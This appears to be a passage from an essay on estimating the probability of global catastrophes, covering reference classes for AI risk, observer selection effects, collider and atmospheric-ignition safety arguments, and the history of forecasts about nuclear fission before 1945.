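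Narayanan and Kapoor consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to use past cases, but they say that AI extinction has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They add that how closely past cases match a new one is a matter of degree. Past results are an excellent guide to coin tosses. For car accidents, they suggest that changing the data might change the estimate by perhaps 20%, which insurers can tolerate. It is harder to choose a reference class for political events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They think AI extinction is far less like anything in the past than any of these events.

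They reject three classes in particular: animal extinctions, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that kill many people. In their view, none of these shows whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it. This is a reasonable objection to using the counts alone, but the classes may still be informative. Animal extinctions provide some evidence about what can happen when a more capable competitor arrives, although they don't show whether an AI would compete.

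A forecaster could instead calculate the probability from a theory, as scientists partly do for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the main unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies the related difficulty that nobody has yet imagined many of the harms advanced AI might cause. Most regulators, by contrast, know in advance which harms to look for and can ask, for instance, how likely a drug is to damage the liver at a given dose.

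That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record gives a sceptic little reason to accept it, because skill at predicting elections need not carry over to AI, and records are almost useless for judging estimates of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower, even for a one-in-a-million danger. Being 95% confident of seeing the first forecaster score better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, both common ways to score forecasts.

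Underestimates of risk are easier to detect than overestimates. If a forecaster gave one chance in a million to dangers that each had a 1% chance, at least one of them would probably happen within a few hundred forecasts. But this test requires hundreds of comparable dangers, and a forecaster who has greatly underestimated the risk of one catastrophe can keep a good record until it happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who call for restrictions must justify their risk estimates. They oppose restricting AI development and recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

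The main difficulty for this position is that a government without a probability estimate still has to decide. Suppose that delaying a technology would cost $10 billion and prevent a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion. A government that compares expected costs should delay if the chance of catastrophe is above one in 10,000. If it allows the technology, it is acting as though the chance is lower, even if nobody has written down an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that expected costs are not enough, because governments also need justifications the public can accept. But their rule about who has to provide the justification is not evidence that the risk is low.

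In a comment below the essay, a reader similarly asked how such uncertain forecasts could justify the essay's confident claim that restrictions on AI would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. Background checks for people who handle dangerous materials might meet both conditions, but a long ban on a useful technology or a complete lack of safeguards probably would not. Governments therefore sometimes have to judge how large the risk is.

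Another commenter pointed out that to judge how much a policy would change a risk, a government needs some idea of what would happen without it. This is fairly clear for asteroids, because impacts are natural events and scientists can estimate the risk assuming nobody tries to deflect one. It is much less clear for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Reference classes have the same problem, because the clean record of past inventions includes the effect of whatever precautions people took at the time and does not show what would have happened without them.

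### Weighting several classes

An analyst can give each reference class a weight instead of choosing one or rejecting them all. If each weight is her probability that the class is the right guide, her overall estimate is found by multiplying each class's estimate by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose she gives most of the weight to the record of inventions and only 5% to the successor species. She leaves out the rows based on years because they do not estimate the chance of harm once AI exists.

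| Reference class | Weight | Estimate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 60% | 1.0% | 0.6 points |
| Past predictions of doom | 25% | 1.9% | 0.5 points |
| Technologies that transformed society | 10% | 25% | 2.5 points |
| Species with a more capable successor | 5% | 93% | 4.6 points |
| **Weighted average** | | | **8.2%** |

Successor species, the class she trusts least, contributes more than half of the average. Even if the other three estimates were zero, the average would be 4.6%. The class she trusts most has little effect. Counting 10,000 inventions instead of 100 would only lower the average to 7.6%. Changing the weight on successor species matters far more. If the other weights keep their proportions, a weight of 1% gives an average of 4.6%, and a weight of 10% gives 12.7%.

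This may be reasonable, because if there really is a 5% chance that building advanced AI resembles creating a successor species, that possibility should worry her more than the others. But it makes the result depend mostly on a weight she chose by intuition. The next largest contribution comes from a class with only two cases, so its 25% estimate mostly reflects Laplace's prior. Weighting the classes equally would give 30%, but she would still be making a choice, because that figure depends on how many classes of each sort she happened to list.

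Freitas Groff took a weighted geometric mean instead, with intuitively lower weights for some classes. This method multiplies the estimates together after raising each to the power of its weight. For the table above, it gives

0.0098^0.6 × 0.0192^0.25 × 0.25^0.1 × 0.93^0.05, or 2.0%.

A very low estimate now has much more influence. If the analyst counts 10,000 inventions, the geometric mean falls from 2.0% to 0.13%. An estimate of zero in any class would make the whole result zero, so Freitas Groff replaced any 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value. The same classes and weights can therefore give 8.2% or 2.0%, depending on how the analyst averages, and the difference grows when the estimates are further apart.

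To defend a weight of 5% for the successor species, the analyst has to argue about what advanced AI would be like. She might ask whether it would pursue its own goals, compete with people for resources and be able to resist being switched off. If all three are true, 5% looks too low, and if none are, the fate of earlier human species has little bearing on the risk.

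## What past survival and natural experiments can show

Of the reference classes that people have used for advanced AI, the 200,000 years of human existence gave the lowest estimate, a 0.05% chance of catastrophe in a century. That record contains no advanced AI. It is also subject to observer selection, a bias that arises here because people can only observe a history in which humanity has not gone extinct.

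### Using the Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not by itself show that planet-sterilising events are extremely rare. Observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however unusual such planets are. Even if cosmic disasters typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, anyone able to think about the question would live in a region that had escaped so far, and would still face a high risk of future disaster.

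We can avoid the bias by looking at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. If any other planet in the solar system had collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, it would still pull on its neighbours and astronomers would have noticed. This approach fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path. It would spread at the speed of light, so it would destroy us before we could see it happening anywhere else.

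To estimate the risk of vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. If sterilising events were frequent, few regions would stay intact long enough for late planets to form and produce observers, so almost all observers would live on planets that had formed early.

Suppose that half of all habitable planets formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and half formed after 9 billion. If sterilising events happen once every τ (tau) years on average, the probability that a region stays intact for a time t is e^(−t/τ). The late planets need their region to last an extra 4 billion years. If τ is 1 billion years, late planets produce observers only e^(−4), or 1.8%, as often as early ones, so an observer would be very unlikely to live on a late one. If τ is 10 billion years, about 40%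 of observers live on late planets. The time that intelligent life takes to evolve makes no difference, because it reduces both groups by the same factor.

Tegmark and Bostrom repeated this calculation with an astronomical model of when habitable planets formed. They ruled out values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence. This rounds to at most one sterilising event per billion years, or at most about a one in ten million chance in the next century. They expected a more detailed model to change this limit only modestly. They said the limit does not generally cover disasters that become possible only with new technology.

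### Do survivors need to correct their records?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivors also underestimate the risk of disasters that only sometimes kill everyone. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given million years, and intelligent life survives such an eruption one time in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and life survives on about 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 still-inhabited planets, 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see.

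Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody can observe. If a disaster has probability P and humanity has probability Q of surviving it, survivors who judge by their own past underestimate P by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The researchers concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly end humanity. They thought the bias affected estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars when those estimates rest mainly on traces found on Earth. Astronomers can partly avoid it by counting asteroids still in orbit.

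Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survivors need make no such correction. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors will see if the chance of an eruption is 50%. But survivors need to reason in the other direction, from what they see to the chance. Suppose their record covers n periods and contains k eruptions, none of them fatal. If the chance of an eruption is p per period and life survives each one with probability q, the probability of this record is proportional to

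p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k.

The last factor is the same for every value of p, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Survivors should therefore draw the same conclusion about p as someone who tossed a coin n times and got k heads.

Thomas explains this as two effects that cancel out. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because frequent ones would probably have killed everyone. But survivors should also expect their history to contain unusually few eruptions, which is a reason to raise the estimate of how often they occur. In Thomas's view, Ćirković and colleagues accounted for only the second effect.

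The disagreement matters most when the event has never occurred. If any occurrence would kill everyone, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)^n, and Laplace's rule puts the chance for next year at the usual 1/(n + 2). Someone who treats her own survival as given, instead of as evidence, has to divide (1 − p)^n by the probability of surviving, which is also (1 − p)^n. The result is 1 for every p, so the record doesn't change her estimate. With a uniform prior, she would still put the chance for next year at 50% after 80 years without the event, while Thomas's approach gives 1.2%.

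Whether survival counts as evidence depends on how the survivors came to be in the sample. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This shows almost nothing about the diet, because nobody still alive can have had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, the diet would look very good.

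Thomas decides which case humanity resembles by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars and is safe from the Earth's volcanoes. She could have seen that life on Earth had died out, so its survival is clearly evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything about its history that Jill knows. The main difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for this to affect their beliefs about volcanoes.

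A critic can object that Jill's reasoning is not straightforward either, because each fatal eruption reduces the number of people who will ever live. Some theories of observer selection start with a person who doesn't yet know who she is. If one possible world contains 10 people and another contains 100, learning that she is one particular person favours the smaller world by ten to one. On such a theory, population size can change the probability of an eruption or even a coin toss. Thomas accepts that his answer is controversial, but thinks we should be able to reason about chance in the ordinary way without first settling on such a theory.

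*Against Anthropic Shadow* describes an imaginary planet where a catastrophe never kills everyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will tend to have had fewer catastrophes, just as survivors of potential extinction events do, but they have no obvious reason to distrust their count of past catastrophes.

For vacuum decay, the choice of method has little practical effect. Thomas calculates that simply counting the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang would rule out values of τ below 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, compared with 2.5 billion years using the Earth's late formation. Observer selection is also less of a problem for catastrophes that would leave many survivors, who could record them.

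### A limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humans have survived to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unidentified ones. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, a species survives t years with probability e^(−μt). At a rate of one in 14,000, humans would have had less than one chance in a million of surviving 200,000 years, and at one in 87,000, they would have had about one chance in ten. The researchers concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the second limit to one in 870,000.

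They also checked for observer selection by supposing that, after our species appeared, it had to pass some further step, such as inventing writing, before anyone could study its history. If this step could happen at any time, the limit of one in 14,000 rises by a factor of only about 1.2, even if the step would normally take billions of years. As in the argument about the Earth's formation, if species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so quickly, and their scientists would see a history of about 1,000 years instead of 200,000.

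The record would be uninformative only if developing science always took close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks the limit needs no correction even if science always takes that long, because the long wait is evidence that extinction is rare.

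Other records less affected by observer selection support the same conclusion. For mammals, the highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about one in 560,000 per year for each species. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. One study estimates that very large volcanic eruptions occur once every 17,000 years. That is more frequent than the limit of one in 87,000 per year, but such eruptions need not kill everyone. People in South Africa thrived before and after an enormous eruption 74,000 years ago. *Extinction of the human species* adds that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live.

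These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Early humans had no nuclear weapons, so their survival provides no evidence about nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. They assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, which past survival cannot confirm or refute. Combined with Kennedy's estimate, that assumption gives an extinction risk of at least one in 3,000 for that year alone, more than four times the highest limit for natural causes.

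The limits are more useful for natural dangers that technology has made worse. Someone who claims that natural diseases have a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, made them at least 14 times as dangerous as before. Under the strictest limit, they would have to be at least 870 times as dangerous.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

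Past survival can also be evidence about a new machine if the machine repeats something that has already happened in nature. Physicists working on the atomic bomb had no natural precedent to rely on. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that in 1942 Edward Teller noticed that an explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. He worried that the heat might fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea, and that each reaction would release enough heat to start more, until the fire had spread around the world.

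The physicists had to settle the matter by calculation. A later Los Alamos report compared the energy that a hot region of air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Electrons in very hot air radiate energy quickly, and because air is transparent, most of this radiation escapes without heating the surroundings. Where measurements were missing, the physicists assumed the more dangerous possibility, for example that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they meet. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but reaching the temperatures where it was smallest would have required bombs far larger than those under consideration.

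Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds this analysis convincing. He notes that the report left open a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work. The report gave no probability of catastrophe, but Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

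Kent could not see how anyone could have meaningfully calculated this number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview with Bethe as evidence that physicists knew ignition was impossible before the first test in July 1945.

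Ord is less comfortable with how the physicists reached their answer. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and the people who made them wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists made a serious error in a similar calculation. They predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield about 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because a form of lithium they had thought inert contributed to the explosion. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and doubts that anyone could have been that confident. He suggests that the project could have asked a separate team to make the strongest case against going ahead.

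### Colliders and cosmic rays

People had similar fears about particle colliders, but in this case comparable collisions had already happened many times in nature. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, people worried that it might cause vacuum decay, make a black hole or create a strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

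Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Moon for 4.5 billion years, some with much more energy than a collider can produce. If each collision counts as a trial, the record contains an enormous number of trials and no disasters. Suppose nature has produced a billion times as many such collisions as a collider will. The rule of three then limits the collider's total risk to about three in a billion. The Moon's survival is also less affected by observer selection than the Earth's, because life on Earth might have survived the Moon's destruction.

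For vacuum decay, which would have destroyed the Earth as well, Tegmark and Bostrom used their own limit of one event per billion years. The Brookhaven safety report had estimated that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do. Dividing their limit by 1,000 gives an upper limit of one in a trillion per year for the risk from colliders.

Such arguments assume that natural and artificial collisions are alike. But a cosmic ray hits matter that is nearly at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through the Moon harmlessly. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would eventually fall into stars and make them explode. Using the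 observed number of exploding stars, the physicists calculated that ten years of running RHIC carried a risk of at most two in 100 million. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival instead, and obtained limits from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on their assumptions.

Kent cautions that these figures are bounds, not estimates. They are all consistent with a risk of zero, which he thinks is correct if current theory is right. He mainly objects that the bounds are too weak to be reassuring when everyone's life is at stake. Someone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether she would go ahead if the risk were that high. With six billion people alive, a risk of two in 100 million corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 to 60,000. Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

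He also found that physicists had misread their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their bound allows about a 63% chance that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time.

Kent uses a comparison with British rules for nuclear waste to argue that the risk of killing everyone should be far below one in 10^15 per year. Kent partly accepts the objection that this limit ignores the benefits of research, which might save many lives, but points out that those benefits could only show that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

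The bounds also depend on theory. To calculate a bound on the risk using the Moon's survival, physicists must make assumptions about how strangelets form, how fast they move and how long they last. If current theory is wrong enough to allow dangerous strangelets, it may also be wrong about these details. The theoretical case for safety and the evidence from cosmic rays are therefore not independent, so the chance that both fail can't be found by simply multiplying their separate chances of failing.

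### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this concern into a formula. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Allowing for error could in principle lower an estimate too, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher.

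One in a thousand is probably too optimistic an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues had around 30 steps, and if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

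An estimate can also be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. Ord and colleagues count Castle Bravo as a failure of the model, because the scientists understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction. When the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

Their most direct example is the safety case for RHIC, which did not account for observer selection. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out and supplied a correction. If Thomas is right, the original argument needed no correction. Either way, experts made or accepted a mistaken argument about a risk to the whole planet.

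The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. This is a prior, the probability a person would have given the catastrophe without the argument. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, a prior of one in a million gives an overall risk of two in a billion. A prior of one half, which Laplace's rule gives before the first trial, raises it to one in 2,000. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what this prior should be.

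Ord and colleagues therefore worked backwards from an acceptable death toll for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, near Geneva. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people. Even if the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. The researchers thought it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, which nobody had yet provided.

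Combining independent arguments can reduce the risk of error. The physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons why black holes from the LHC would be harmless. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already done any damage they could. And if black holes were both stable and uncharged, any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The true figure is probably higher, because all three rely partly on the same physics.

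Critics have objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, holding the pencil seems just as dangerous as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

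### Which technologies have a natural counterpart

Natural trials are most informative when nature has produced the same mechanism of harm at least as strongly as people will, and far more often. Colliders are among the few technologies that come close to meeting this standard, though the particles they leave behind differ in speed from those left by natural collisions.

An engineered microbe resembles the microbes that cause natural diseases, which humans have survived for 200,000 years. But someone who wanted to cause harm could try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. Reflective particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere would act much like the haze from a large volcanic eruption. That haze clears within a few years, however, so eruptions are weak evidence about spraying that continues for decades. Advanced AI has no close counterpart. More capable species displaced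 earlier humans, but those species were not machines that someone had built.

Natural events have produced only some of the effects of nuclear weapons. Asteroid impacts have thrown up enough dust to darken the sky, as soot from burning cities might after a nuclear war. But the chance of such a war depends on how many weapons governments build and whether they use them, and natural records contain no evidence about either.

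## What could be known about nuclear weapons before 1945

Before July 1945 there were no nuclear explosions to count. But physicists had argued for more than forty years about whether anyone could release the energy inside atoms, and they left a dated record of what they knew and expected. We can therefore imagine an assessor in 1914, 1933 or 1939 who has only the evidence available at that date, and compare her estimate with what happened. Here she estimates whether the technology would arrive, not how much harm it would do.

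### Plenty of energy and no trigger

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stayed slightly warmer than its surroundings, so its atoms had to be supplying energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace how scientists interpreted this over the next four decades. The chemist Frederick Soddy wrote in 1903 that the Earth was a "storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. His former collaborator Ernest Rutherford wrote more cautiously in a 1904 textbook that if anyone could control how fast radioactive elements broke down, a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy.

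Soddy also saw that the break-up of one radioactive atom did not lead to another, whereas in a chemical explosive each molecule that breaks up can set off its neighbours. Every attempt to speed up radioactive decay had failed. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells assumed that someone would succeed, and described cities destroyed by atomic bombs. Anderson points out in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that Wells set the discovery in 1933, almost exactly when physicists learned to make ordinary elements radioactive. Rutherford mentioned the novel in a lecture in April 1914 and said that the idea "does not at present seem at all promising". Nothing an assessor could have read that year gave her a reason to expect the discovery in 1933 rather than share Rutherford's doubt.

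In the 1920s, scientists' expectations about releasing atomic energy varied widely. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought it was inevitable, whether it happened soon or in a century. J. B. S. Haldane, who later published the rule that gives some probability to an event never happening, expected people to travel to the Moon first. The American physicist Robert Millikan argued from measurements of atomic weights that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and that these made up less than 1% of all matter. Badash and colleagues object that 1% of the Earth's accessible crust is still a very large amount, and that Millikan ignored the energy available from fusing light elements.

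Rutherford used a different argument in a 1922 letter to a friend. If such a disintegration were feasible, he wrote, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This resembles the argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years. In 1939, after helping to explain how uranium splits, Otto Frisch similarly concluded that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, since deposits of it still existed. Both men overlooked that people could purify and arrange uranium in ways not found in the deposits around them.

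### Moonshine

In 1932, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, James Chadwick identified the neutron, which has no electric charge and can therefore enter a nucleus without being repelled. At the same laboratory that year, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them with a machine they had built. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, whereas even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

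Rutherford had this sort of result in mind when he spoke to the British Association in September 1933. Badash and colleagues quote him as saying that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. That was a correct statement about existing methods. Anderson gives a shorter version without the qualification, which dismisses all talk of releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale. In that form the remark is a forecast, and it was wrong within a decade.

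The Associated Press asked other scientists what they thought. Three, including Isidor Rabi of Columbia University, agreed with Rutherford about the technical limits. H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that physicists had stopped discovering fundamental principles. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in California, said the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship".

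Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper and wanted to prove Rutherford wrong. While crossing a street, he realised that an element whose atoms emitted two neutrons when split by one could sustain a chain reaction. One split would cause two more, then four, then eight. Soddy had found that radioactive decay lacked this step. After 80 doublings, a single generation would contain about 10^24 splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of the same kind of reaction that year.

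Even an assessor who knew Szilard's secret would have had reason for doubt, because Szilard had a mechanism but no element that would make it work. He suggested beryllium and later indium, but neither was suitable. In the last days of 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Other physicists had also become more pessimistic. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Rutherford thought that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, but only if someone could produce the neutrons in quantity with little energy. In January 1939 an official American report on energy resources still described atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically".

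### Why fission came as a surprise

Physicists split uranium for more than four years without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934 and believed they were making heavier elements. Ord notes that the chemist Ida Noddack proposed the correct explanation that year, but she offered no proof and had little influence.

Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, explain why researchers had wrongly assumed that bombarding uranium with neutrons must yield products close to uranium in the periodic table. The only particles they had known nuclei to emit carried one or two units of charge. Their assumption relied on a count of zero, since nobody had reported a nucleus breaking into large pieces in four decades of experiments.

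The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were reluctant to believe their own results in December 1938, when they found barium, an element from the middle of the periodic table, in uranium they had bombarded. They wrote that accepting this went "against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and that a series of coincidences might have misled them. In *On the belated discovery of fission*, Pearson (2015) calls fission "totally unexpected", in contrast to the neutrino and the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted long before anyone found them.

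The four decades of experiments were weaker evidence than they seemed. Most could not have revealed fission, since nobody had fired neutrons at uranium before 1934. After 1934 the count of zero fissions was false, because fission was happening in several laboratories. The researchers mistook its products for something else, partly because they thought a nucleus could not split that way.

Once the explanation was available, opinion changed quickly. Lise Meitner and her nephew Frisch calculated that each split nucleus released about 200 million electron volts. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr exclaimed that they had all been fools. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the electrical pulses it produced, and within minutes he suggested that it should also release neutrons. He was soon talking about bombs. Szilard cabled the Admiralty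 to ignore his request to withdraw the patent.

### Fermi's ten percent

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus released, which nobody had measured. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work secret until they knew the number. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when asked how remote, he said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

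*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is one of many accounts that repeat this exchange. The story comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968). The exact figure deserves some caution, because Szilard was a party to the argument and later events had vindicated him by the time he recalled it.

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart quotes Szilard's account of his disagreement with Fermi. Both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. They could have disagreed this way even if they had thought a chain reaction equally likely. An event with a ten percent chance is unlikely, but that chance can justify a great deal of effort to prevent or prepare for it. Fermi was already investigating. An entry dated 29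 January 1939 in the notebook of Anderson, then his student, lists the experiments that Fermi wanted to do at once.

By mid-March, groups at Columbia and in Paris had detected the neutrons. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two. For a chain reaction to continue, an average of at least one neutron from each fission must cause another fission, while the rest may escape or be absorbed by other atoms. With two neutrons per fission, half must cause another fission, so Weart describes a chain reaction as looking "only barely possible". In April the Paris group published a figure of 3.5, which would require only 29%. The true value is about 2.5, which requires 40%.

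The measurement in the Paris paper, published on 22 April, prompted more government action in a week than decades of speculation about atomic energy had. On 24 April, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 26 April, a British minister asked officials to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could, and on 29 April a German conference decided to secure all the uranium in Germany.

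Most physicists still did not expect a bomb soon. Badash and colleagues studied letters, notebooks, newspapers and later recollections, and found that physicists discussed bombs openly in 1939 but generally thought the next generation would build them, if anyone did. They doubted that anyone could obtain enough of the right material or bring it together fast enough to explode. The British physicist George Thomson gave a nuclear power source an even chance and a bomb a much smaller one, but thought a slim chance still had to be investigated. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, did not think a bomb could be made.

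### A factory the size of a country

The right material for a bomb appeared to be uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Bohr suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons were splitting only this form. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the rest of the uranium, so a factory has to separate it using the small difference in weight. In April Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". Ord gives the better-known version, in which Bohr said it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory".

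Bohr accepted that the physics worked. Later that month he told a meeting in Washington that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy the area around a laboratory for many miles. His doubt was about industry, and he was partly right. The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, was so large that when he saw it he joked that he had been right all along. But at its peak it used about 0.4% of the country's economic output and 0.2% of its workforce.

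The size of the factory needed depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back in. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Britain, estimated "something like a pound or two", about 50,000 to 100,000 times less than Perrin's larger figure.

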